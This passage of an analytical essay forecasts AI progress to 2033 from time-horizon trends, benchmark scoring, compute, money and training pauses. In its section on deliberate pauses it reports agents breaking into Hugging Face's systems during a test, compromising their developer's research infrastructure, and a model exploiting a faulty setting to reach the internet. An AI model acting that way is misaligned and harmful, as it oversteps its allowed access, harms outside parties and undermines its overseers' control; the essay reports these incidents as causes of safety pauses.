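The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published chart, which contained an error. Even the slower of these paths steepens sharply, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. If Todd's forecast of 6 hours is right, the horizon will fall short of that path by a factor of 20, or about 17 months of progress at a doubling time of four months (author's arithmetic). A forecast can therefore be on pace for a year and still miss badly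 if it puts most of the growth near the end.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from the AI Futures Project dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one it missed on SWE-bench, and some of its predictions about computing power. The scenario's political predictions had done worse than its technological ones. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies lacked the security that the scenario gave OpenBrain.

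Three months later, progress now appeared to be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model forecast in August had given this less than a 4% chance. However, METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall factor between 1.3 and 3, so the five-month figure could easily be wrong, and it is too early to conclude that *AI 2027* was right.

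Other public scorecards are harder to use as evidence of speed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, is about competition between developers, not the speed of progress. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, but a miss can mean that the predicted event happened too late, in another form or not at all.

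### Expecting the old trend to return

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the earlier, slower trend would return. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

Ajeya Cotra made almost exactly this compromise, though she had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart was about 5 hours. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster than that trend, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Starting from 5 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours after eleven and a half months, and one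 of four months gives about 37. The geometric mean of these two results is 24 hours (author's arithmetic).

By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below Cotra's year-end forecast of 24 hours, but with ten months left, she now thought her forecast was implausibly low. Because METR's estimate was very uncertain, she also looked at individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

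That second guess may be too high. If recent models have a time horizon of about 40 hours in November and it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach around 50 hours at the end of December (author's arithmetic). This would be twice her January median but half her March figure. METR's harder tasks make the comparison imperfect, and Cotra had doubted that METR could measure such long horizons.

### Reading benchmark scores as a straight line

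Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores linearly. A benchmark usually contains tasks of varying difficulty. As models improve, they first solve a few easy ones, then pass through the many of middling difficulty, and finally pick off the hardest. The score follows an S-shaped curve even if the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. The simplest such curve is the logistic, which becomes a straight line when one plots the logarithm of the odds:

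$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a+rt$$

Here $s$ is the score as a fraction, $t$ is time, $a$ sets the starting level and $r$ is the speed of improvement. The left-hand side rises by 0.71 when the score goes from 2% to 4%, by 0.81 when it goes from 10% to 20%, and by only 0.20 when it goes from 10% to 12%. So a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made nearly as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, although the first gain looks small in percentage points.

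The next table assumes that a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in one period and then keeps improving at the same underlying rate. The last row shows the prediction from adding two points each period (author's arithmetic).

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Straight line | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

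The rows are hard to tell apart for the first two periods, especially when scores are noisy. By the sixth period they differ by 46 points, even though the underlying ability does not accelerate.

Near the top of the curve, forecasters risk the opposite error, overestimating progress, because the same effort adds fewer percentage points. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% within months. That is an increase of 0.79 in log-odds, about as large as going from 10% to 20%. Scores actually rose to 74.5%, an increase of 0.13. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that benchmarks move quickly on the steep part of the curve, but the curve is steepest at 50%, and SWE-bench scores had already reached 72%.

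The logistic curve doesn't explain every miss. On Cybench, the score rose nearly twice as much as the median forecaster predicted, even in log-odds (author's arithmetic), so those forecasters also underestimated the speed of progress. A forecaster still has to estimate the growth rate $r$, and a new training method can change it.

### What the record supports for 2033

A run of forecasts that were too slow is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are few questions and the errors are correlated. If models improve faster than expected, scores rise on several coding and mathematics benchmarks at once, and revenue probably grows too, so one surprise can make several forecasts wrong. Most of the capability questions also concern tasks that a program can check, and hardly any of the results are relevant to household robots or the judgement of a good lawyer.

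Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results toward finding that forecasters were too slow. If AI beats a December 2026 forecast by July, that forecast already counts as too slow, but one that is too fast can't be marked wrong until December. Todd published his scorecard in October, so some overoptimistic forecasts for the end of the year may not have failed yet. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue could turn out to be one of them.

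Short-range accuracy has also been a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts are better. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much can be inferred from them.

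A few months of evidence has moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts by a year or more. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August his median was November 2027. In November 2026 the team forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

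Eighteen months of results also can't show which doubling time will hold for seven years. If capabilities double every four months but a forecast assumes seven, a forecast as short as Cotra's would be too low by a factor of only 2.4, while a forecast for December 2033 would be too low by a factor of about 550 (author's arithmetic).

The record counts against the common assumption that progress will return to its old pace simply because the recent pace is unusual. The LEAP experts' medians imply a sharp slowdown. This could still happen, but it would take a specific cause, such as a shortage of computing power or money, and the panel's published medians don't show what that cause would be.

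## Computing power, money and decisions to pause

A shortage of computing power would slow every domain at once, because the same kinds of chips train and run models for programming, mathematics and biology. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far such a shortage would put METR's time horizon behind its trend. The model is simple enough to follow by hand, and its result depends heavily on one assumption.

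### From computing power to the time horizon

The model starts with training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, and with the quality of the algorithms:

$$Y=F(AC)$$

Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ measures how efficient the algorithms are. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculations, $A$ doubles. $F$ can be any smooth function that turns the product $AC$ into a time horizon.

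Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda,\beta>0$$

$E$ is experimental compute, the calculations that researchers spend on trying out ideas. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage rate at which algorithms improve, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. As $A$ grows, that rate falls unless $E$ grows too. It settles where the two balance:

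$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g$ stands for the growth rate of each quantity. A company that stopped adding experimental compute would keep finding better algorithms, but at an ever lower rate. Putting this into the first equation gives the growth rate of the horizon:

$$g_Y=\varepsilon\left(g_C+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)=\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The second step holds if training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's total research compute, which grows at rate $g$. Up to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

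If compute growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold, its growth rate halves, because a fourfold increase is two doublings. The horizon's doubling time then lengthens from seven months to 14, or from four months to eight. By the author's arithmetic, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach about 2,700 hours by the end of 2033 if it doubled every 14 months, compared with 180,000 if it doubled every seven; it would reach about 63,000 hours if it doubled every eight months, compared with 100 million if it doubled every four.

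Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, bending slightly downwards at the top. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long (author's arithmetic). Allowing for the bend lengthens the delay from any slowdown, and the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Two families are too few to settle which version is right.

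The most important assumption is that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress accelerates without extra chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equations, halving compute growth still lowered horizon growth by about 45%. But they assumed that research staff would grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. On their estimates, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold (author's arithmetic). No company could hire at that rate, so the extra labour would have to come from AI.

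Whitfill and colleagues estimated dates using OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly, and they extended the final rate beyond 2030. Under these assumptions, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

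These dates already look late. A one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) is about two doublings from 40 hours, which at four months each would put it in mid-2027 (author's arithmetic). The time horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, but compute growth hasn't doubled, so the ratio between the two growth rates hasn't stayed fixed. The model is more useful for estimating the effect of a given slowdown in compute growth than for predicting milestone dates.

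### How fast computing power is growing

OpenAI's spending has so far kept up with the projection. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still reported that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

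None of this tests the part of the projection that produces the long delays, because the projected slowdown only begins around 2028, but OpenAI's later plans give some guide. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, a little more slowly than before. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports commitments, made by October 2025, of about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion. Reaching 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 1.4-fold a year from the end of 2027, or about 1.8-fold in computing power (author's arithmetic). Growth would therefore slow sharply unless OpenAI signs more contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he eventually wants to add a gigawatt every week.

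OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023. There are hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

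A company can outgrow its suppliers only by taking a larger share of what they make. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. At some point between those two dates, their growth has to slow towards that of the whole industry. For their computing power to keep quadrupling each year after that, investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would reach $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of what the world now produces in a year (author's arithmetic).

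Companies can also train bigger models without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year by then, its growth would slow to about 3.2-fold a year once runs stopped lengthening, unless developers used more chips to compensate (author's arithmetic).

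### Limits that could bind before 2033

The electricity supply for AI can't keep growing at this rate until 2033. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and its capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI alone would need about 2,900 gigawatts six years later, close to 600 times New York City's consumption (author's arithmetic). This calculation doesn't show when electricity will start to limit growth, and more efficient chips will get more computing from the same supply. But the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so the supply for 2030 depends on decisions that companies and utilities make in the next year or two.

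Long construction times could slow growth in computing power before any resource runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors, unsure of the returns, will increase their spending perhaps tenfold at a time rather than a thousandfold at once, and will see what the resulting models earn before deciding whether to spend more. Each round takes longer than the last. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a large new data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

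Since then, the opposite has happened. Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in money terms, and the company's spending has since tripled each year. Epoch AI itself gave some reasons to doubt the argument, such as the fact that Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument may apply later, when companies need new chip factories and can no longer get enough chips by outbidding other buyers.

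Memory could limit growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two) limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, so a memory shortage could slow growth in 2027 or 2028, but manufacturers have time to relieve it before 2033. Better use of the hardware also helps. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

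Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents, a unit that compares chips with Nvidia's H100, would be available for training by the end of the decade. That would allow a single training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. The bottom of the range now looks too low, since sellers had already delivered about 20 million H100 equivalents for all purposes by the end of 2025.

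The same study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that the sparse models developers now favour, which use only a small part of the network for each word, need far more text for a given amount of compute. It estimates that a large 2026 model would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than the 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss in performance. Since the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, five passes over the archive would support a training run with about nine times the compute of the 2026 model's, or about a year and a half of growth if compute quadruples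 each year (author's arithmetic). This limit applies to learning from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so developers can keep using more compute for training after the text runs out.

Money seems more likely than chips or data to determine the pace after 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. They would then have to borrow, raise new capital or slow down. In Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital says that only AGI could justify the investments planned for the coming decade. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio warns that an unforeseen technical obstacle could cause a financial crash, although he considers stalled progress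 unlikely. The analyst Benedict Evans replies that the sums are large but possible, since the oil and gas industry spends some $600 billion every year. AI investment has since passed that figure.

Demand has so far supported the spending. OpenAI's annual compute bill is about $50 billion and Anthropic's is running at nearly $40 billion. Together that is slightly less than their combined annualised revenue, which had passed $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That conclusion is convincing for the next year or two. But if the two companies' compute bills keep tripling each year, they will reach about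 $2.4 trillion a year in 2029 (author's arithmetic), and the companies would need more revenue than that to break even.

If investors lose patience and total spending stays flat at its 2027 level, computing power would still grow, because the old chips would keep running and each year's money would buy better ones. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 30% a year, as it has in the past, and nobody retires the old chips, the world's stock of computing power would grow about twelvefold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033, or 1.5-fold a year on average (author's arithmetic).

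The next table applies the model of Whitfill and colleagues to that case and three faster ones. In every row, the 50% horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027, when it reaches about 380 hours. After that, the middle column assumes that fourfold compute growth goes with a four-month doubling time, as it has recently, while the right-hand column assumes that it goes with a seven-month doubling time, as on the longer trend. All figures are the author's calculations.

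| Growth in compute per year after 2027 | Horizon at end of 2033, recent ratio | Horizon at end of 2033, long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | about 100 million hours | about 475,000 hours |
| 2.5-fold | about 1.5 million hours | about 42,000 hours |
| 2-fold | about 195,000 hours | about 13,000 hours |
| 1.5-fold (flat spending) | about 15,000 hours | about 3,100 hours |

Even the lowest figure is about a year and a half of one person's work, nearly 80 times the horizon in November 2026. So flat spending would severely slow progress on tidy software tasks but not stop it. A deeper slowdown would need either a crash in which companies cut their spending or diminishing returns like those Whitfill and colleagues saw hints of at the top of their data. The slowdown would also come sooner if spending stopped growing before 2028.

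### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

Progress could also slow even if companies keep adding chips as fast as before. Much of the speed-up since 2024 came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. At first this training used very little of the total compute, so a company could increase it a hundredfold without much effect on its budget. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does.

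For example, suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget that grows fourfold a year. If its share rises to 50% over two years, its compute grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. In the third year, with the share held at 50%, growth drops to fourfold (author's arithmetic). If the extra progress came from the 28-fold growth, it should fade then. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected, for this reason, that the time horizon's doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027.

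That hasn't happened yet, since neither the time horizon nor the ECI had slowed by November 2026. OpenAI was also preparing a large new reinforcement-learning run in August, which suggests it expected further gains from the method. But the forecast runs to the end of 2027. Epoch AI has only limited data on how much compute closed frontier models have used since early 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much cheap growth is left.

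The argument also depends on no other method taking over when this one is exhausted. Reinforcement learning was such a method, and few forecasts made before 2024 allowed for it. Even if the doubling time returns to seven months, the models will keep their earlier gains. The top right-hand figure in the table, 475,000 hours, corresponds roughly to this case, with the fast growth ending in December 2027 and compute still growing fourfold a year. The end of the fast growth would therefore affect capabilities in 2033 less than flat spending would.

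### Deliberate pauses

In 2026, safety concerns led OpenAI to slow its own work for the first time. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

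Within a month of the first pause, OpenAI again stopped training its strongest models, because in September a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get partial access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after agents that OpenAI had set to attack its defences found previously unknown flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

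| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, summer | 2 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | at most 39 days, counted from 20 July | up to 5.5 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, September | 11 days | about 1.5 weeks |

The first two rows overlap, so the total is between three and a half and seven weeks. The author's estimates assume that a week without training delays later models by a week. This probably overstates the delay, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August and its researchers could work on other things.

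The release record fits a delay of weeks better than one of months. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, at most 11 weeks later. If each day of the September pause delayed that release by a day, it would have come out around 6 November without the pause. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the new model 62 points on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against about 57 for the old one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps. Not everyone found the new model an improvement in use, and thezvi describes it as having very high intelligence but very little wisdom.

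The release can't narrow the estimate much further. Seven weeks of progress at the recent pace adds about two ECI points (author's arithmetic), and two models released in the same month can easily differ by more than that.

The new safeguards may slow progress as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of the company's computing power, it would cancel about seven weeks of growth at fourfold a year (author's arithmetic). It applies to only part of it, so the actual loss is smaller, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does.

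A pause at one company also slows that company more than it slows the frontier. In the weeks between the two Astra models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries need tools to coordinate their pace, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, several leading safety experts had asked countries to coordinate in a public letter. In August, at least, the US government left the decision to the company. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the model.

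Pauses of this length make little difference by 2033 unless they recur. At a four-month doubling time, a single seven-week delay lowers the time horizon on any later date by about 24%. If every leading developer lost seven weeks every year, the doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to 4.6, reducing the horizon at the end of 2033 by a factor of about seven. A coordinated one-year halt would reduce it by a factor of eight, and a two-year halt by a factor of 64 (author's arithmetic). These factors are upper limits if builders keep adding data centres during the halt, because training would then resume on many more chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, about half of the horizon's growth comes directly from larger training runs, and developers could recover that half soon after restarting.

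Pauses could plausibly recur, because OpenAI's rules tie them to its models' capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity, and the company expects later models to need more safeguards.

Few forecasts account for decisions to pause. Among the survey questions, only AI Impacts' question about tasks largely excludes a long halt, and most of the others leave respondents to decide whether to allow for one. Extrapolations of METR's trend also leave out pauses. Whitfill and colleagues' projection follows planned spending, so it would miss a halt in which companies kept buying chips but stopped training on them. If developers agreed on a long halt, the dates from AI Impacts and from the extrapolations would need to be later by up to the length of the halt.

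## Software engineering and computer security

Software development has the longest record of measured AI progress, mainly because METR built its time horizon around it. The table shows 50% horizons for selected models. The first five values come from Lee, and the last two from METR's old chart and Faisal's account of the November 2026 update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
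| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on a harder set of tasks |

Values differ somewhat between editions of the chart because METR has changed its tasks. For example, it first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The series also has gaps because METR lacks the staff to test every release.

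Between GPT-4 and o1 the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every 6.3 months. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months (author's arithmetic). The value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the true value is 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range for that model, the doubling time is 4.8 months, still shorter than the earlier 6.3 months.

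The speed-up may be larger than it looks on the chart. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises close to linearly elsewhere, which makes the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range. All of the growth since then has been above 30 minutes, and models crossed that harder range in less time than the easier one.

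### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR had been running out of hard tasks for most of the year. The tasks it used to estimate its original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, and METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision, had already increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

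According to Newsroom America, the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

According to Faisal's account of the update, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is about tenfold growth a year. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. The update differs in its tasks and choice of models, so the change from 89 to 110 days is not good evidence of a slowdown.

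If the estimate had the same relative margin of error as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 220 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the reported pace (author's arithmetic). The harder tasks should narrow that range, because METR can again find tasks that the best models fail. They also weaken the human side of the comparison, because people need so long to do them. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $9,000 at $75 an hour, the middle of METR's earlier pay range. For a 1,000-hour task, the wages would be $225,000, before bonuses and failed attempts (author's arithmetic).

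### Witkin's objections

Nathan Witkin's best-known complaint, made in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. He draws on a list of differences that METR itself published. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment changes little unless the AI changes it. METR also rated the tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

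He is right that the result deserved more attention. But it describes models from early 2025 and earlier, whose horizons were about an hour at best, and we can't tell from a low success rate on one date how fast the rate is rising. METR had also been fairly open about the limits of the measurement, writing in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that the link between longer horizons and real-world impact was unclear.

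Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of that collection has public solutions. Of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, he could trace 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would inflate some scores and not others, which makes any single horizon harder to interpret. They are a less convincing explanation for the trend, because solutions that were public in early 2025 were available to the developers of both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the horizon grew about 13-fold between those two models.

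Witkin's most serious objection concerns the engineers METR hired. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the horizons are based on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. METR also paid by the hour, so engineers could earn more by working slowly. Witkin mentions the bonuses METR offered to counter this, but they were larger than his criticism implies. On a task that took four hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would get a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest, while working an extra hour would earn $75 (author's arithmetic). An engineer with no hope of being the fastest still had a reason to take longer.

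METR's method of averaging times probably matters more than the pay, because it counted only successful attempts. People failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. If most people fail a task and one quick engineer finishes it in five hours, it counts as a five-hour task. Hard tasks therefore look shorter than they are, which makes the models' horizons too short.

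*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the reported pace (author's arithmetic). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the code is public. The result is also plausible because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

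An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out in this way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR reports. METR now relies on estimated times for most of its longest tasks, and those estimates could be too long or too short.

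METR has dealt with part of Witkin's criticism by removing some flawed tasks, adding many new ones and beginning to test open-ended work. His objection to the human sample has become more serious for the newest models, because their results rely on estimates of how long people would take rather than on timing a few hired engineers. This is a good reason not to take "a working week" literally as a description of what GPT-6 Astra can do. Naam notes that a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer on whom METR bases its times. At ten times the speed, a week's work would take about half a day.

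### From finished tasks to finished software

Companies are so far producing a lot more code but only somewhat more software, which is less than we would expect if AI can do a week's programming. In a study by He and colleagues, 802 developers' pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

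A formula from computer design called Amdahl's law shows how a large gain can turn into a small one. Suppose coding makes up a fraction $f$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

With $k=2.8$ (a 180% increase) and $S=1.3$, $f$ is about 0.36, so the two findings are consistent if coding was a little over a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. If AI also halved the time for everything else, releases would roughly triple (author's arithmetic).

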